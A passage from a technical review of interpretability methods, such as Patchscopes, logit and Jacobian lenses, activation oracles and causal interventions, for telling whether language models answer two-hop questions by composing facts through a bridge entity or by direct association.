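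False successes may also come from facts stored in the model's weights. Suppose the copied state encodes only the song. If it is inserted into the target prompt at an early layer, most of the model's layers still process it, and they could retrieve the performer of Imagine. The model could then write "Imagine: Imagine is a song by John Lennon", which a check for Lennon's name alone would count as a success, or it could output Lennon directly. In either case the second run would have done the first hop. Biran and colleagues argue that if a model can extract the entity from a state in the target prompt, it can probably also do so while answering the question. That is reasonable, but it shows only that the model could have derived Lennon from the state, which is a weaker claim than that it had already done so.

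*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence of a third problem, that familiar word associations can override the inserted state while the model is writing. This could produce a false success or hide a real one, depending on which name the association makes more likely.

### How often Patchscopes finds the bridge entity

Biran and colleagues applied the procedure to two groups of questions for each model. In the first group, the model answered the two-hop question and the first-hop question correctly. In the second, it knew both facts but got the two-hop question wrong. Each group had between 172 and 656 items. The researchers looked for the bridge entity at the end of the song title and for the answer entity at the end of the prompt:

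| Model | Bridge entity found, correct items | Bridge entity found, failed items | Answer entity found, correct items | Answer entity found, failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

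Finding the bridge entity barely predicts success in some of these models. LLaMA 3 8B had the same detection rate on questions it answered correctly and questions it failed, and Pythia 6.9B had a slightly higher rate on the ones it failed. The detections on failed questions could still be correct, because a model can work out that Lennon performed Imagine and then fail to identify his spouse. Biran and colleagues explain many of the failures this way. We therefore can't use the failed questions to measure the false positive rate, because nobody knows how many of them should have come up negative.

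The answer entity gives a better idea of how often Patchscopes misses information that is present in the hidden states. When a model answers "Yoko Ono", its states at the end of the prompt must contain enough information to produce that name. Patchscopes still missed the answer entity in 14–29% of correctly answered items. Biran and colleagues attribute these misses to approximations in decoding hidden states. Longer names might also contribute, since the model has to finish the name in the target prompt, which doesn't include the question.

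If Patchscopes missed bridge entities as often as it misses answers, and never found one that wasn't there, LLaMA 2 7B would have represented the bridge entity in 77% of the correct items (0.56/0.73) rather than 56%. Almost half (47%) of the negative results, which make up 44% of items, would then be wrong, so a negative result would be weak evidence about any single item. The true miss rate for bridge entities could well be higher than for answers, because the model is about to output the answer but never has to output Lennon's name. If Patchscopes sometimes found bridge entities that the model hadn't represented, the 77% estimate would be lower.

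Detection also depends on the position searched. Biran and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity at the end of the prompt, and in LLaMA 2 7B they found it there for 41% of correct items, usually in later layers. Because they report the two positions separately, the share of items with a detection at either position could be anywhere from 56%, if every item detected at the end of the prompt was also detected at the other position, to 97%, if no item was detected at both.

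Pythia and LLaMA 2 date from 2023 and LLaMA 3 from 2024, so the rates in the table indicate how the method behaves but shouldn't be used as estimates for current models.

### Newer lenses

Researchers have since improved on both decoders. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer. They make a small change to a hidden state, work out how much it would change the states after the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and average the effect over 1,000 text samples. For each layer this gives a matrix J, and the lens reads a hidden state h as

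softmax(W norm(J h))

where norm is the same kind of rescaling as before. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, calls the method a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, and notes that it identifies the variables in a computation without showing how the model computes them.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate word, counting a success if that word ranked near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, but it was only modestly better than the logit lens on multi-hop prompts.

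The comparison also included the tuned lens, an older refinement trained to match the model's final prediction. On the Mars prompt, it showed the answer, "red", from 38% of the model's depth onward, displacing the intermediate step. It predicted the model's output better than the other two lenses but was the worst at exposing intermediate steps. A decoder's accuracy at predicting answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will find a bridge entity.

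The Jacobian lens still reads one token at a time. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 126 multi-hop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, and its success fell sharply as the intermediates got longer. For photosynthesis, it could show only "phot". Their template lens handles whole words. To build it, they had Claude write passages that stop just before a given word would appear, then averaged the model's hidden states at the stopping points. The template lens's success was roughly constant across lengths, but it sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does. It also needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

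Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to avoid that preparation. In their example, the prompt is about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the bridge entity is "black hole" and the answer is "event horizon". A token-level lens first returns "black", and the model generates possible completions. The method then puts each candidate in a fixed prompt, records the resulting hidden states, and measures how closely they match the state under study. This comparison can distinguish "black hole" from other candidates such as "black coffee".

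The test covered five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts for each. Concept Lens ranked the bridge entity in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better. The template lens did so for 21.7%, mainly because its word list contained only about a quarter of the target entities. Concept Lens had its lowest rates on Qwen3.6 27B, with 23.1% from the Jacobian lens and 40.3% from the R-lens.

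Most of the failures happened because the method never proposed the right candidate. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the list, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts. This result is more relevant to labelling benchmark items, because a benchmark of two-hop facts normally records the bridge entity, so the method doesn't have to propose it. Reading all 52 layers they used in Qwen3.6 27B takes about four seconds per prompt, so a dataset the size of SOCRATES (7,232 items) would take around eight hours.

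The 80–99% figure is hard to interpret because the prompt describes the concept. A hidden state that only summarises words about gravity and trapped light may resemble "black hole" whether or not the model has identified the concept. A random ranking would put the concept in the top ten less than 1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because it doesn't account for this resemblance. Gong and colleagues showed that swapping in the hidden state from a paired prompt moves the ranking towards the other prompt's concept, so the ranking does depend on the state. They also acknowledge that the model may not represent the expected intermediate at all. To use the ranking for labelling, researchers would need to measure how often a closely related wrong concept, such as "neutron star", also reaches the top ten.

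### Sparse features and decoders that write sentences

A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Lindsey and colleagues detected a bridge entity this way when they found features for Texas on the Dallas prompt. The features come without names. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model has to label each feature by deciding what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common, and the label may fail on different data. There may also be no feature for the exact entity. If the closest match to John Lennon is a feature for the Beatles, the experimenter has to decide whether that counts as detecting Lennon.

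Activation oracles are more flexible. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that takes hidden states as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), developers train oracles on questions whose answers they know from the source text. The bridge entity is missing from the text by design, so to find it, the oracle must do something its training did not directly reward. The wording of the question can also help the oracle guess the answer. An oracle that receives the state at "Imagine" and the question "Who performed this song?" could recognise the song and recall the performer from its own knowledge. "Which person is this state about?" would provide fewer clues.

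Oracles can also miss the target concept and name a close associate instead, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes. For the Imagine question, a close associate of Lennon could be McCartney or, more problematically, Ono. There seem to be no published detection rates for comparing oracles with Patchscopes on bridge entities.

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, describes a hidden state in a short English text. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the state from the text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the training objective as minimising

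1 − cos(reconstructed state, original state)

on average, so that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Nobody has to supply questions or correct answers for this stage of the training.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the descriptions can reveal information the model doesn't readily report. They asked Qwen3 8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the request, it guessed better from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text. But the descriptions often contain false claims, and a false mention of Lennon would look the same as a true one. Rewarding verifiable claims during a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate.

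Another limitation is that the standard version in their study reads only layer 24. On six models trained to keep a secret word, it recovered the word more reliably from an earlier layer, even though it had never trained on that layer. A version that received 28 layers at once did better on these models. This matters for two-hop questions because Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity usually appears in early layers at the song title and in later layers at the end of the prompt.

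Training for reconstruction may also do little to make the verbaliser name the bridge entity. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the same model, so it presumably already encodes the fact that Lennon performed Imagine. If a description mentions only "the performer of Imagine", the reconstructor may be able to fill in Lennon's part of the hidden state itself. That description would then score about as well as one that names him.

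Bazzani and Mossing's test that most resembles a two-hop question somewhat supports this worry. Qwen3 8B had to answer maths problems immediately, and a language model judged whether the description of its last hidden state mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Success on this test rose early in training and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

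## Does finding the bridge entity show that the model used it?

Suppose a decoder finds John Lennon's name in the hidden state at "Imagine". The model may still have gone straight from the song to Yoko Ono without using the name. It might recall the performer of any famous song as soon as it reads the title, whatever the prompt asks. To find out whether the answer depended on Lennon, an experimenter needs a causal intervention, which means changing something inside the model and seeing what happens to the answer.

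A model can also hold the bridge entity in a form that the second hop can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes transformers trained on a simple two-hop task and tested on combinations unlike those in training. The test used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with a state from another. On the new combinations, the models completely failed to get from the bridge entity to the answer. Their training had never required them to treat an entity produced by the first hop as the same thing as an entity supplied to the second. The paper proposes adding training examples in which an entity maps to itself.

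### Strengthening the bridge entity

The recall score of Yang and colleagues measures how strongly the logit lens reads the first token of the bridge entity's name. In a second experiment, they raised this score slightly and checked whether the model's output moved towards the output it gives when the prompt names the bridge entity outright. For the Imagine question, the two prompts would be "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". Each produces a probability distribution over the next token. If p2 is the distribution for the two-hop prompt and p1 the one for the one-hop prompt, their consistency is

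−½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

where H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts the other. A higher score means more similar outputs. Comparing whole distributions has an advantage over checking for the right answer. A model that is wrong about Lennon's wife should be wrong in the same way on both prompts, and the score can detect that.

To raise the recall score, the researchers moved the hidden state x at the end of the description in the direction that increases the score fastest:

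x + α ∇EntRec(x)

They then worked out whether consistency would rise or fall for a very small α. If it would rise, they counted the second hop as present. A model with random weights passes this test half the time.

The pass rate peaked at 64% in LLaMA 2 7B, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model, so the second hop did not improve with model size as the first hop did. The rate was much higher for some types of question, exceeding 80% in all three models for questions about the founder of the university a person attended. But the test records only the direction of the effect, so an item passes whether Lennon contributes most of Ono's probability or almost none of it. In addition, the 7B model's peak came at layer 30, which leaves only one layer to carry the information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

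Yang and colleagues then counted the items that passed both tests. In the 7B model, 46% did so when the first test replaced the song and 38% when it replaced the relation, compared with 25% by chance. This is weak evidence that some items use the full two-hop route, because the separate pass rates almost predict it. If the two results were unrelated, 71% × 64% = 45% of items would pass both tests with a new song, and 63% × 64% = 40% would with a new relation. If instead 28% of the items used both hops and always passed both tests, while the rest passed the second test half the time, about 50% would pass both with a new song. The observed 46% is closer to the figure for unrelated results, though the comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers. An item that passes the first test seems barely more likely to pass the second, which is a bad sign for using the pair as an item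 label.

The evidence for the best question types is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports the two-hop route in more than 80% of their prompts, but the threshold was 0.8 × 0.8, so a type qualified if 64% of its prompts passed both tests.

### Blocking the route and repeating layers

Biran and colleagues used a blunter intervention. Attention is the only way information moves between positions in a transformer, so they stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the last token of "Imagine". They did this in windows of seven consecutive layers, because earlier work had found that the transfer is spread over several layers. If blocking attention in a window made the model stop giving the correct answer, they concluded that those layers carried critical information.

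They report the blocking results only in combination with two decoding methods, so the rate for blocking alone is unknown. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered items, depending on the model. A higher rate wouldn't show that the model went through Lennon, because blocking attention to "Imagine" removes everything the model has stored there, including the identity of the song. A model that goes directly from "Imagine" to Ono also needs that information, so both kinds of model would fail.

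Their other intervention, back-patching, tests an explanation for wrong answers. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge of whom he married. The researchers took a hidden state from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, so the model could use the layers in between again. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on whether they patched the end of the song title or the end of the prompt.

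These rates count an item as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs. The model could also supply both facts for every failed item, so the correct answer may often have been a close second that a random disturbance could push into first place. Repeating the procedure with states from unrelated prompts would show how often that happens. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since only some of the pairs work.

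*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about editing models' knowledge, split such failures into those where the model could answer the second relation correctly when it reached the same bridge entity from some other starting point, and those where it never could. Back-patching tended to work better for the first group. For the second, copying the state from the end of the description to the end of the prompt usually helped more. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the description in about half of the second group, but at the end of the prompt in only 18%, against 68% of correctly answered items. If the model identified the bridge entity but never passed it on to the end of the prompt, the entity can't have contributed to a second hop there.

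All this is useful for explaining failures. It says little about correct answers, where the choice between composition and direct association arises.

### When the bridge entity competes with the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studies prompts with the opposite word order, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. A model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "mother" can't depend on the word "spouse". That state is the same as in the prompt "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother is", and in the upper layers it prepares the model to output "Maria".

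The researchers took 568 prompts of this kind, all about people, and compared how LLaMA 2 7B ranked three names. The correct answer came first in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, the top-ranked name was the spouse of the person named in the prompt, who for Mozart would be Constanze.

To trace the errors, they developed a method called logit flow. It scores each neuron in the deeper layers by how much its output v increases the log probability of the predicted token s when added to the current hidden state h:

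log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

It then looks for earlier neurons that activate the most important of these. When the model wrongly answered with the bridge entity, the position of the first relation ("mother") had more influence than in correct cases. Yu and colleagues think the model picks up Maria from this position at around layer 28, with only a few layers left. Those layers raise the score for Leopold, but they raise Maria's more.

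In these failures, the bridge entity strongly affects the output by displacing the correct answer. It may also compete with the answer, more weakly, when the model answers correctly. Removing Maria would then lower Leopold's probability by taking away some of its support, and raise it by eliminating the main competing answer. If the two effects cancelled out, Leopold's probability would hardly change, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model had not used Maria. Experimenters therefore have to track the bridge entity's score as well as the answer's when they intervene.

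### Replacing the bridge entity

The most convincing test is to replace the bridge entity with another and predict the new answer. If the model used John Lennon to reach Yoko Ono, replacing Lennon's representation with Jay-Z's should make it answer Beyoncé. Simply damaging the model could also stop it from answering Yoko Ono, but would be unlikely to make it answer Beyoncé.

Yao, Fang and colleagues ran this test on many questions, including one that asks for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. They replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. Such swaps succeeded 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the second relation, for instance changing "official currency" to "capital" so that the answer should become Paris, worked only 56% and 55%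 of the time, respectively. Either the models store the relation in a less compact form or the patch often missed it.

Lindsey and colleagues did a more detailed version with Claude 3.5 Haiku on a single prompt, which asks for the capital of the state where Dallas lies (Austin). They first built a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features stand in for the original model's MLP neurons, and used it to trace which features affected which others. They grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph:

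- The Dallas features activate a group of features related to Texas.
- The word "capital" activates a group that favours naming a capital city.
- These two groups together raise the score for Austin, partly through features specific to saying "Austin".
- A direct link also runs from the Dallas features to the features for saying "Austin", without going through Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the original model. Normally the model gave Austin a probability of 98%. Suppressing the Dallas features also switched off the Texas features, and the model then still named state capitals, but the wrong ones, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, it answered Sacramento with a probability of 97%. Similar swaps made it answer Atlanta for Georgia,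 Victoria for British Columbia, Beijing for China and Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire.

This is very good evidence that a two-step route exists and affects the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the model relied on the route through Texas for its original answer, because the interventions were much stronger than the activity they replaced. The researchers set the Texas features to minus two times their original value instead of just switching them off. They set the California and Georgia features to twice their normal strength, and those for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire to eight times.

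The method would also be hard to apply to a whole benchmark. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. A person also has to decide which features belong to "Texas", and annotators could disagree.

### What a swap shows when both routes are active

The Dallas graph contains a two-step route and a direct one, so it is worth working out what a swap would show in such a case. Suppose each possible answer to the Imagine question gets a score and the model outputs the answer with the highest. Lennon adds some amount to Ono's score, and the direct association between Imagine and Ono adds some more. The best unrelated answer has a score of 2. If the experimenter removes Lennon and inserts Jay-Z at normal strength, Beyoncé gets a score of 5, and at double strength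 she gets 10. The table shows what the model would answer:

| Ono's score from Lennon | Ono's score from direct association | Share from Lennon | Lennon removed | Jay-Z inserted, normal strength | Jay-Z inserted, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 100% | Unrelated answer | Beyoncé | Beyoncé |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | Ono | Beyoncé | Beyoncé |
| 4 | 6 | 40% | Ono | Ono | Beyoncé |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | Ono | Ono | Beyoncé |
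| 0 | 3 | 0% | Ono | Beyoncé | Beyoncé |

Removal identifies only the item that depended entirely on Lennon. The double-strength swap gives the same result for every item, so it can't tell them apart. The normal-strength swap does better but gets the last item wrong. The model never used Lennon for that item, but it still switches to Beyoncé because its direct association with Ono was weak.

Once the experimenter has removed Lennon, his original contribution has no effect on which answer wins. Beyoncé wins if her new score is higher than the score the direct association gives Ono. A successful swap therefore shows that the model can perform the second hop from an inserted entity, and that the direct association was too weak to keep Ono ahead. It doesn't show that the model performed the second hop from Lennon in the original run. The 85% and 97% success rates may partly reflect the model's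 ability to use an inserted entity. To measure Lennon's contribution, the experimenter also has to record how much removing him lowers Ono's score (6, 6, 4, 0 and 0 in the table).

The same arithmetic can be applied to Dallas. Let b be Texas's normal contribution to Austin's score and d the contribution of the direct link. Setting the Texas features to minus two times their value would give Austin a score of d − 2b. If California is worth as much to Sacramento as Texas is to Austin, doubling it gives Sacramento 2b. Sacramento wins if

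2b > d − 2b, or d < 4b

So the answer could change even if the direct link had supplied almost 80% of Austin's original score. Effects inside a real model won't scale this neatly, and there is no evidence that the direct link was that strong, but the change to Sacramento doesn't rule it out.

A swap can also fail on an item that the model answered by composition. The model may represent Lennon both at the song title and at the end of the prompt, so replacing one representation may leave the other usable. A swap in a late layer may come after the model has used the representation. Trying every position and layer would reduce these misses but would also give the swap many more chances to succeed by accident on each item.

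The source of the replacement state also matters. The easiest way to get a representation of Jay-Z is to run "The spouse of the performer of 99 Problems is" and copy the hidden state from the end of the song title, but that state also contains information about the song. If the model directly associates 99 Problems with Beyoncé, the swap can succeed through that association, without a second hop from Jay-Z. Taking the state from a text that mentions Jay-Z but none of his songs would avoid this.

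Some controls from a test of written reasoning would help here. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses questions about invented entities and replaces the entity named in one of the model's written steps. The answer can then change to the one the replacement implies, change to something else, or stay the same. Only the first outcome supports composition, since a change to some other answer may just mean that the intervention disrupted the model. One control inserts an entity from a different item, which is unrelated to the current question. Another alters the supporting fact itself, which should change the answer.

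For the Imagine question, a comparable control would be to swap Lennon for Jay-Z in "The spouse of John Lennon is". This prompt names Lennon, so the answer has to depend on him. If the swap fails even there, its failure on the two-hop question is not evidence that the model answered without using Lennon.

### When the answer survives

The table also shows why removing a bridge entity that the model was using can leave a correct answer unchanged. In the second row, the model used both routes, but either alone would have put Ono first. Lennon supplies most of her score, but the direct association is enough to keep her ahead without him.

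Later layers may also compensate for what the experimenter removes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models can have redundant routes to an answer, and cite 2023 research by Thomas McGrath and colleagues on self-repair, in which other parts of a model make up for a disabled part. Removal then underestimates the bridge entity's contribution. If Lennon normally adds 6 to Ono's score but later layers restore 5 when Lennon is removed, the measured effect is only 1. A swap may cause less compensation because the model still has a normal-looking entity to work from, but this would need testing.

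In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deleted the wording of the first hop from multi-hop prompts, leaving, for example, "The spouse of Imagine is". GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA could still give the correct answer in certain cases. *Layer-Order Inversion* describes this as answering after "first-hop knowledge is removed" and treats it as a challenge to strictly sequential accounts. But the deletion left the stored fact intact, so the models could have filled in the missing step. *Knowledge Circuits* illustrates the finding with one case and gives no rate, though it reports that the effect was much weaker in a model with alignment training.

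Yao, Fang and colleagues later tested whether models do fill in the missing step. They selected questions that Llama 3 8B could answer without the first relation. Biran and colleagues' filter would have discarded these questions as shortcuts. They then edited the model's stored first-hop fact, the equivalent of changing which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and asked the full question again. In about 65% of cases, the model gave the answer that followed from the edited fact. This would be hard to explain if the model had been going directly from the tower to Paris. Among these questions, the filter would probably have removed more that the model answered by composing the two facts than ones it answered directly.

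However, the 65% figure is surprisingly high. On the same model, the same editing method led to correct answers on only 1–10% of multi-hop questions in the MQuAKE benchmarks. Those questions have up to four hops, so the comparison isn't fair, but the difference is large enough that the result is worth repeating with another editing method. The other 35% are also ambiguous, since an edit can fail to reach the second hop.

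An answer could also survive because the model treats the whole query as a single relation. Yao, Zhang and colleagues give the example of merging "hometown" and "language" into "mother tongue". They identified each question's circuit, the parts of the model that mattered for answering it, by disabling connections one at a time and keeping those whose loss lowered the probability of the answer. The circuit for the two-hop question contained 70% of the components from the second-hop circuit and 71% of those from the circuit for the merged relation. These overlaps are too similar to show whether the model took two hops or used the merged relation.

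### A label or a share?

If both routes contribute to an answer, reporting how much each contributed may be more accurate than choosing one label. One way to define each route's share is causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. The method compares the effect of changing only the bridge entity with the effect of changing the whole question.

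Take the second row of the table, where Lennon adds 6 to Ono's score and the direct association adds 4. Ono leads Beyoncé by 10. If the prompt named 99 Problems instead, and the two routes had the same strengths, Beyoncé would lead by 10, a total change of 20. Now keep Imagine in the prompt and replace only Lennon with Jay-Z, at a strength matching Lennon's. Ono keeps the 4 points from the direct association and Beyoncé gets 6, so Beyoncé leads by 2. The lead has changed by 12, and

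12 / 20 = 60%

This matches the share in the table. Changing the song while holding Lennon in place would change the lead by 8, or 40%, and the two shares add up to 100%.

The shares add up to 100% because the example assumes that the effects of removing each route do. If each route instead compensates for the loss of the other, removing either one might change the lead by only 2. Each route would then have a share of 10%, and the remaining 80% could not be assigned to either route alone. A single share would be misleading for such an item, so it would be better to report both and treat a total far below 100% as a sign of redundancy.

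The choice of scale also affects the result. *Layer-Order Inversion* measures the effect of corrupting a hidden state as the fall in the correct answer's probability:

P(clean) − P(patched)

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which is about written reasoning, uses the fall in log probability instead. It compares this fall with the fall from a placebo, the same intervention at randomly chosen positions, to help separate a specific effect from general disruption. But probability and log probability can both understate a route's contribution when the model is confident. In the second row, Ono starts 8 points ahead of the best unrelated answer. If the points are the model's raw scores and these are the only two possible answers, her probability is 99.97%. Removing Lennon, who supplied 60% of her score, cuts her lead to 2 points, but her probability only falls to 88% and her log probability only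 falls by 0.13. The difference between the two answers' raw scores doesn't have this problem.

A researcher could still use a two-way label by calling an item composed if the bridge entity's share is above 50%. The label would be well defined as long as the shares add up to roughly 100%, but it loses more information when more items fall near the middle. The exact threshold hardly matters if most shares are close to 0% or 100%, whereas if many are between 40% and 60%, a small change in the intervention could reverse many labels. There seems to be no published distribution of these shares for two-hop questions, so it's unclear which case is closer to the truth.

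The best measure also depends on what the label is for. An engineer who plans to change the performer of Imagine wants to know whether the model's answer about the spouse will change too. A normal-strength swap tests this almost directly and gives a yes-or-no result. Someone measuring a model's ability to combine facts may care more whether Lennon alone would have been enough to produce the right answer. He would have been in the second and third rows of the table, since 6 and 4 are both higher than the unrelated answer's 2, but a 50% threshold would label only the second row as composed. For that purpose, the experimenter should block the direct association and leave Lennon in place. This is harder because the model needs the song to identify Lennon.

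## How well do existing methods sort individual items?

Measuring how much the bridge entity contributes to an answer takes several interventions per question. Researchers have also tried reading one number from inside the model and comparing it with a threshold, which takes less computation. The two most developed methods sort items into groups that differ in sensible ways, but neither is reliable enough yet to label individual items. Khandelwal and Pavlick have no reference labels for their score. The other method has a reported accuracy of about 90%, but on one model almost 40% of its "composed" labels are wrong.

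An early method, from *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), finds the MLP neurons that contribute most when a model answers each single-hop question, then measures how active they are during the two-hop question. If the neurons for either fact are much less active than they were during its single-hop question, the item counts as a shortcut. By this rule, 44% of Mistral 7B's correct answers without written steps were shortcuts, compared with 39% for LLaMA 2 7B and 28% for LLaMA 3 8B.

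The results of an intervention in the same study fit these labels poorly. Switching off the first fact's neurons made 32% of Mistral's correct answers wrong, yet the rule had labelled 56% of the correct answers as using both facts. So at least 23% of the correct answers were labelled as composed but stayed correct without the neurons that supposedly supplied the bridge entity. Self-repair might explain some of these, or the neurons may hold only part of the fact.

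### Ranking the intermediate result

Khandelwal and Pavlick score an item by how visible the intermediate result becomes. For the film *Cape Fear*, directed by Martin Scorsese, they apply the logit lens after every layer, at every token from the title to the end of the prompt, and look up the rank of "Martin". The score is the reciprocal of the best rank:

score = max over layers and positions of 1 / rank("Martin")

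Some tasks have two possible intermediate results, and either one counts. To add 100 to 922 and double the sum, a model could add first and get 1,022, or double first and get 1,844.

The analysis covers only items for which Llama 3 3B got every step right. The researchers dropped six of their 18 tasks because fewer than ten such items in each also had a correct combined answer. One of the six, finding a singer's birth year from a song title, is the closest task to the Imagine question.

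The finding that 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 is weaker evidence for two distinct groups than it seems. A score of at least 0.5 means the token reached first or second place somewhere, and a score below 0.1 means it never reached the top ten, so only peak ranks 3 to 10 fall in between. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a word that peaked at rank 12 is in the same group as one that peaked at rank 50,000. A histogram of the logarithm of the rank would test this better. The pattern does hold in four other models, with 77–85% of examples at the extremes.

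The score is only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), so it isn't just a measure of how well the model does. It correlates much more strongly with how well a single shift fits the task (r² = 0.65, and 0.61–0.75 in the other four models). This is some independent evidence that the score tracks a difference in processing. But the correlation compares whole tasks, so it can't show that the score separates two items from the same task. The correlation also falls to r² = 0.30 when a version of Patchscopes replaces the logit lens.

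Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the lens can miss what a hidden state represents. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested this with 1,302 facts linking creative works to their authors, all of which Qwen2.5 7B could give when asked. When a text stated the author's name, the lens ranked it in the top ten 78% of the time. When a text only described the author, as a two-hop question does, the lens did so at most 0.1% of the time in any layer from 8 to 26, so fewer than 2% of the authors could have reached the top ten in even one of those 19 layers.

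A top-ten rank corresponds to a score of at least 0.1. If the lens works as badly for film directors in Llama 3 3B, nearly every film item would get a low score even if the model had identified every director. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a direct answer, although the lens might still detect the name at one of the other positions that Khandelwal and Pavlick search.

### Copying the intermediate result into another run

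Khandelwal and Pavlick copied hidden states between related tasks to test whether the visible intermediate results affect the answer. For example, the model translates the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish (authentic, auténtico) in one run and the antonym of "philosophical" into German (practical, praktisch) in another. They took the hidden state from the German run at the point where the intermediate result was most visible and inserted it into the Spanish run at layer 18. If that state carries "practical" and the model uses it, the answer should move towards the Spanish "práctico".

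On average the predicted answer rose by only 0.20, presumably in reciprocal rank, while the original answer fell by 0.95. So the patch nearly always removed the original answer but much less often produced the one that composition predicts. The German answer, "praktisch" in this example, rose by 0.24, which suggests that the copied state also carried that answer or the instruction to translate into German. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the antonym was present in the copied state and had a causal effect. That seems right for the average item, but many individual items may not have responded.

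Their most relevant result for item labels comes from two tasks that start with a product and ask for its maker's chief executive or headquarters, which let the researchers compare items of the same type. The effects were smaller than for antonyms, but they were larger for items scoring at least 0.5 than for items scoring 0.2 or less. In the arithmetic tasks, the copied state mainly transferred its own final answer, which gives little evidence about the intermediate result. They report no such test for film directors, where it would have been most useful.

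### Counting related words

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, look for words related to the bridge entity as well as its name. One of their questions asks for the primary language of the country where Machu Picchu is located, so the bridge entity is Peru and the answer is Spanish. Their measure, the attribute rate (AR), takes three steps:

1. Apply the logit lens to the hidden state at the last token of "Machu Picchu" and keep the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens.
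2. Retrieve Wikipedia paragraphs about Peru, split them into tokens, and remove common words and fragments of words.
3. Calculate the share of the 1,000 tokens that appear in those paragraphs. This is AR(bridge).

Doing the same with text about Spanish gives AR(answer). The Attribute Rate Ratio is

ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

The researchers calculate the log ratio of the bridge entity's AR to the answer's AR over a window of four to seven consecutive layers, around the point where the bridge entity's rate stops rising. They label an item as composed if the log ratio is positive and as direct otherwise. In LLaMA 2 7B, the items they regard as composed had an average AR of 58% for the bridge entity and 38% for the answer, which gives log(58/38) = 0.42. The items they regard as direct averaged 5% and 35%, which gives −1.95.

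Using related words avoids relying on the first token of a name but creates other problems. An entity with more retrieved text, or more varied text, will match more tokens regardless of what the model is doing. Text about the bridge entity and the answer can also be very similar. For example, pages about John Lennon and Yoko Ono share so many words that the sign of the ratio could depend on small differences between the pages.

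The 5% figure is also surprisingly low. The top tokens for the Eiffel Tower include "monument", "Seine" and "Lyon", all of which are likely to appear in text about France. The calculation is worth repeating with equal amounts of text for each entity.

### The two reference sets

To test the ratio, Yang, Sun and colleagues needed items whose route they already knew. They started with two-hop questions that each model answered correctly (4,728 for LLaMA 2 7B) and used behavioural filters to build two sets.

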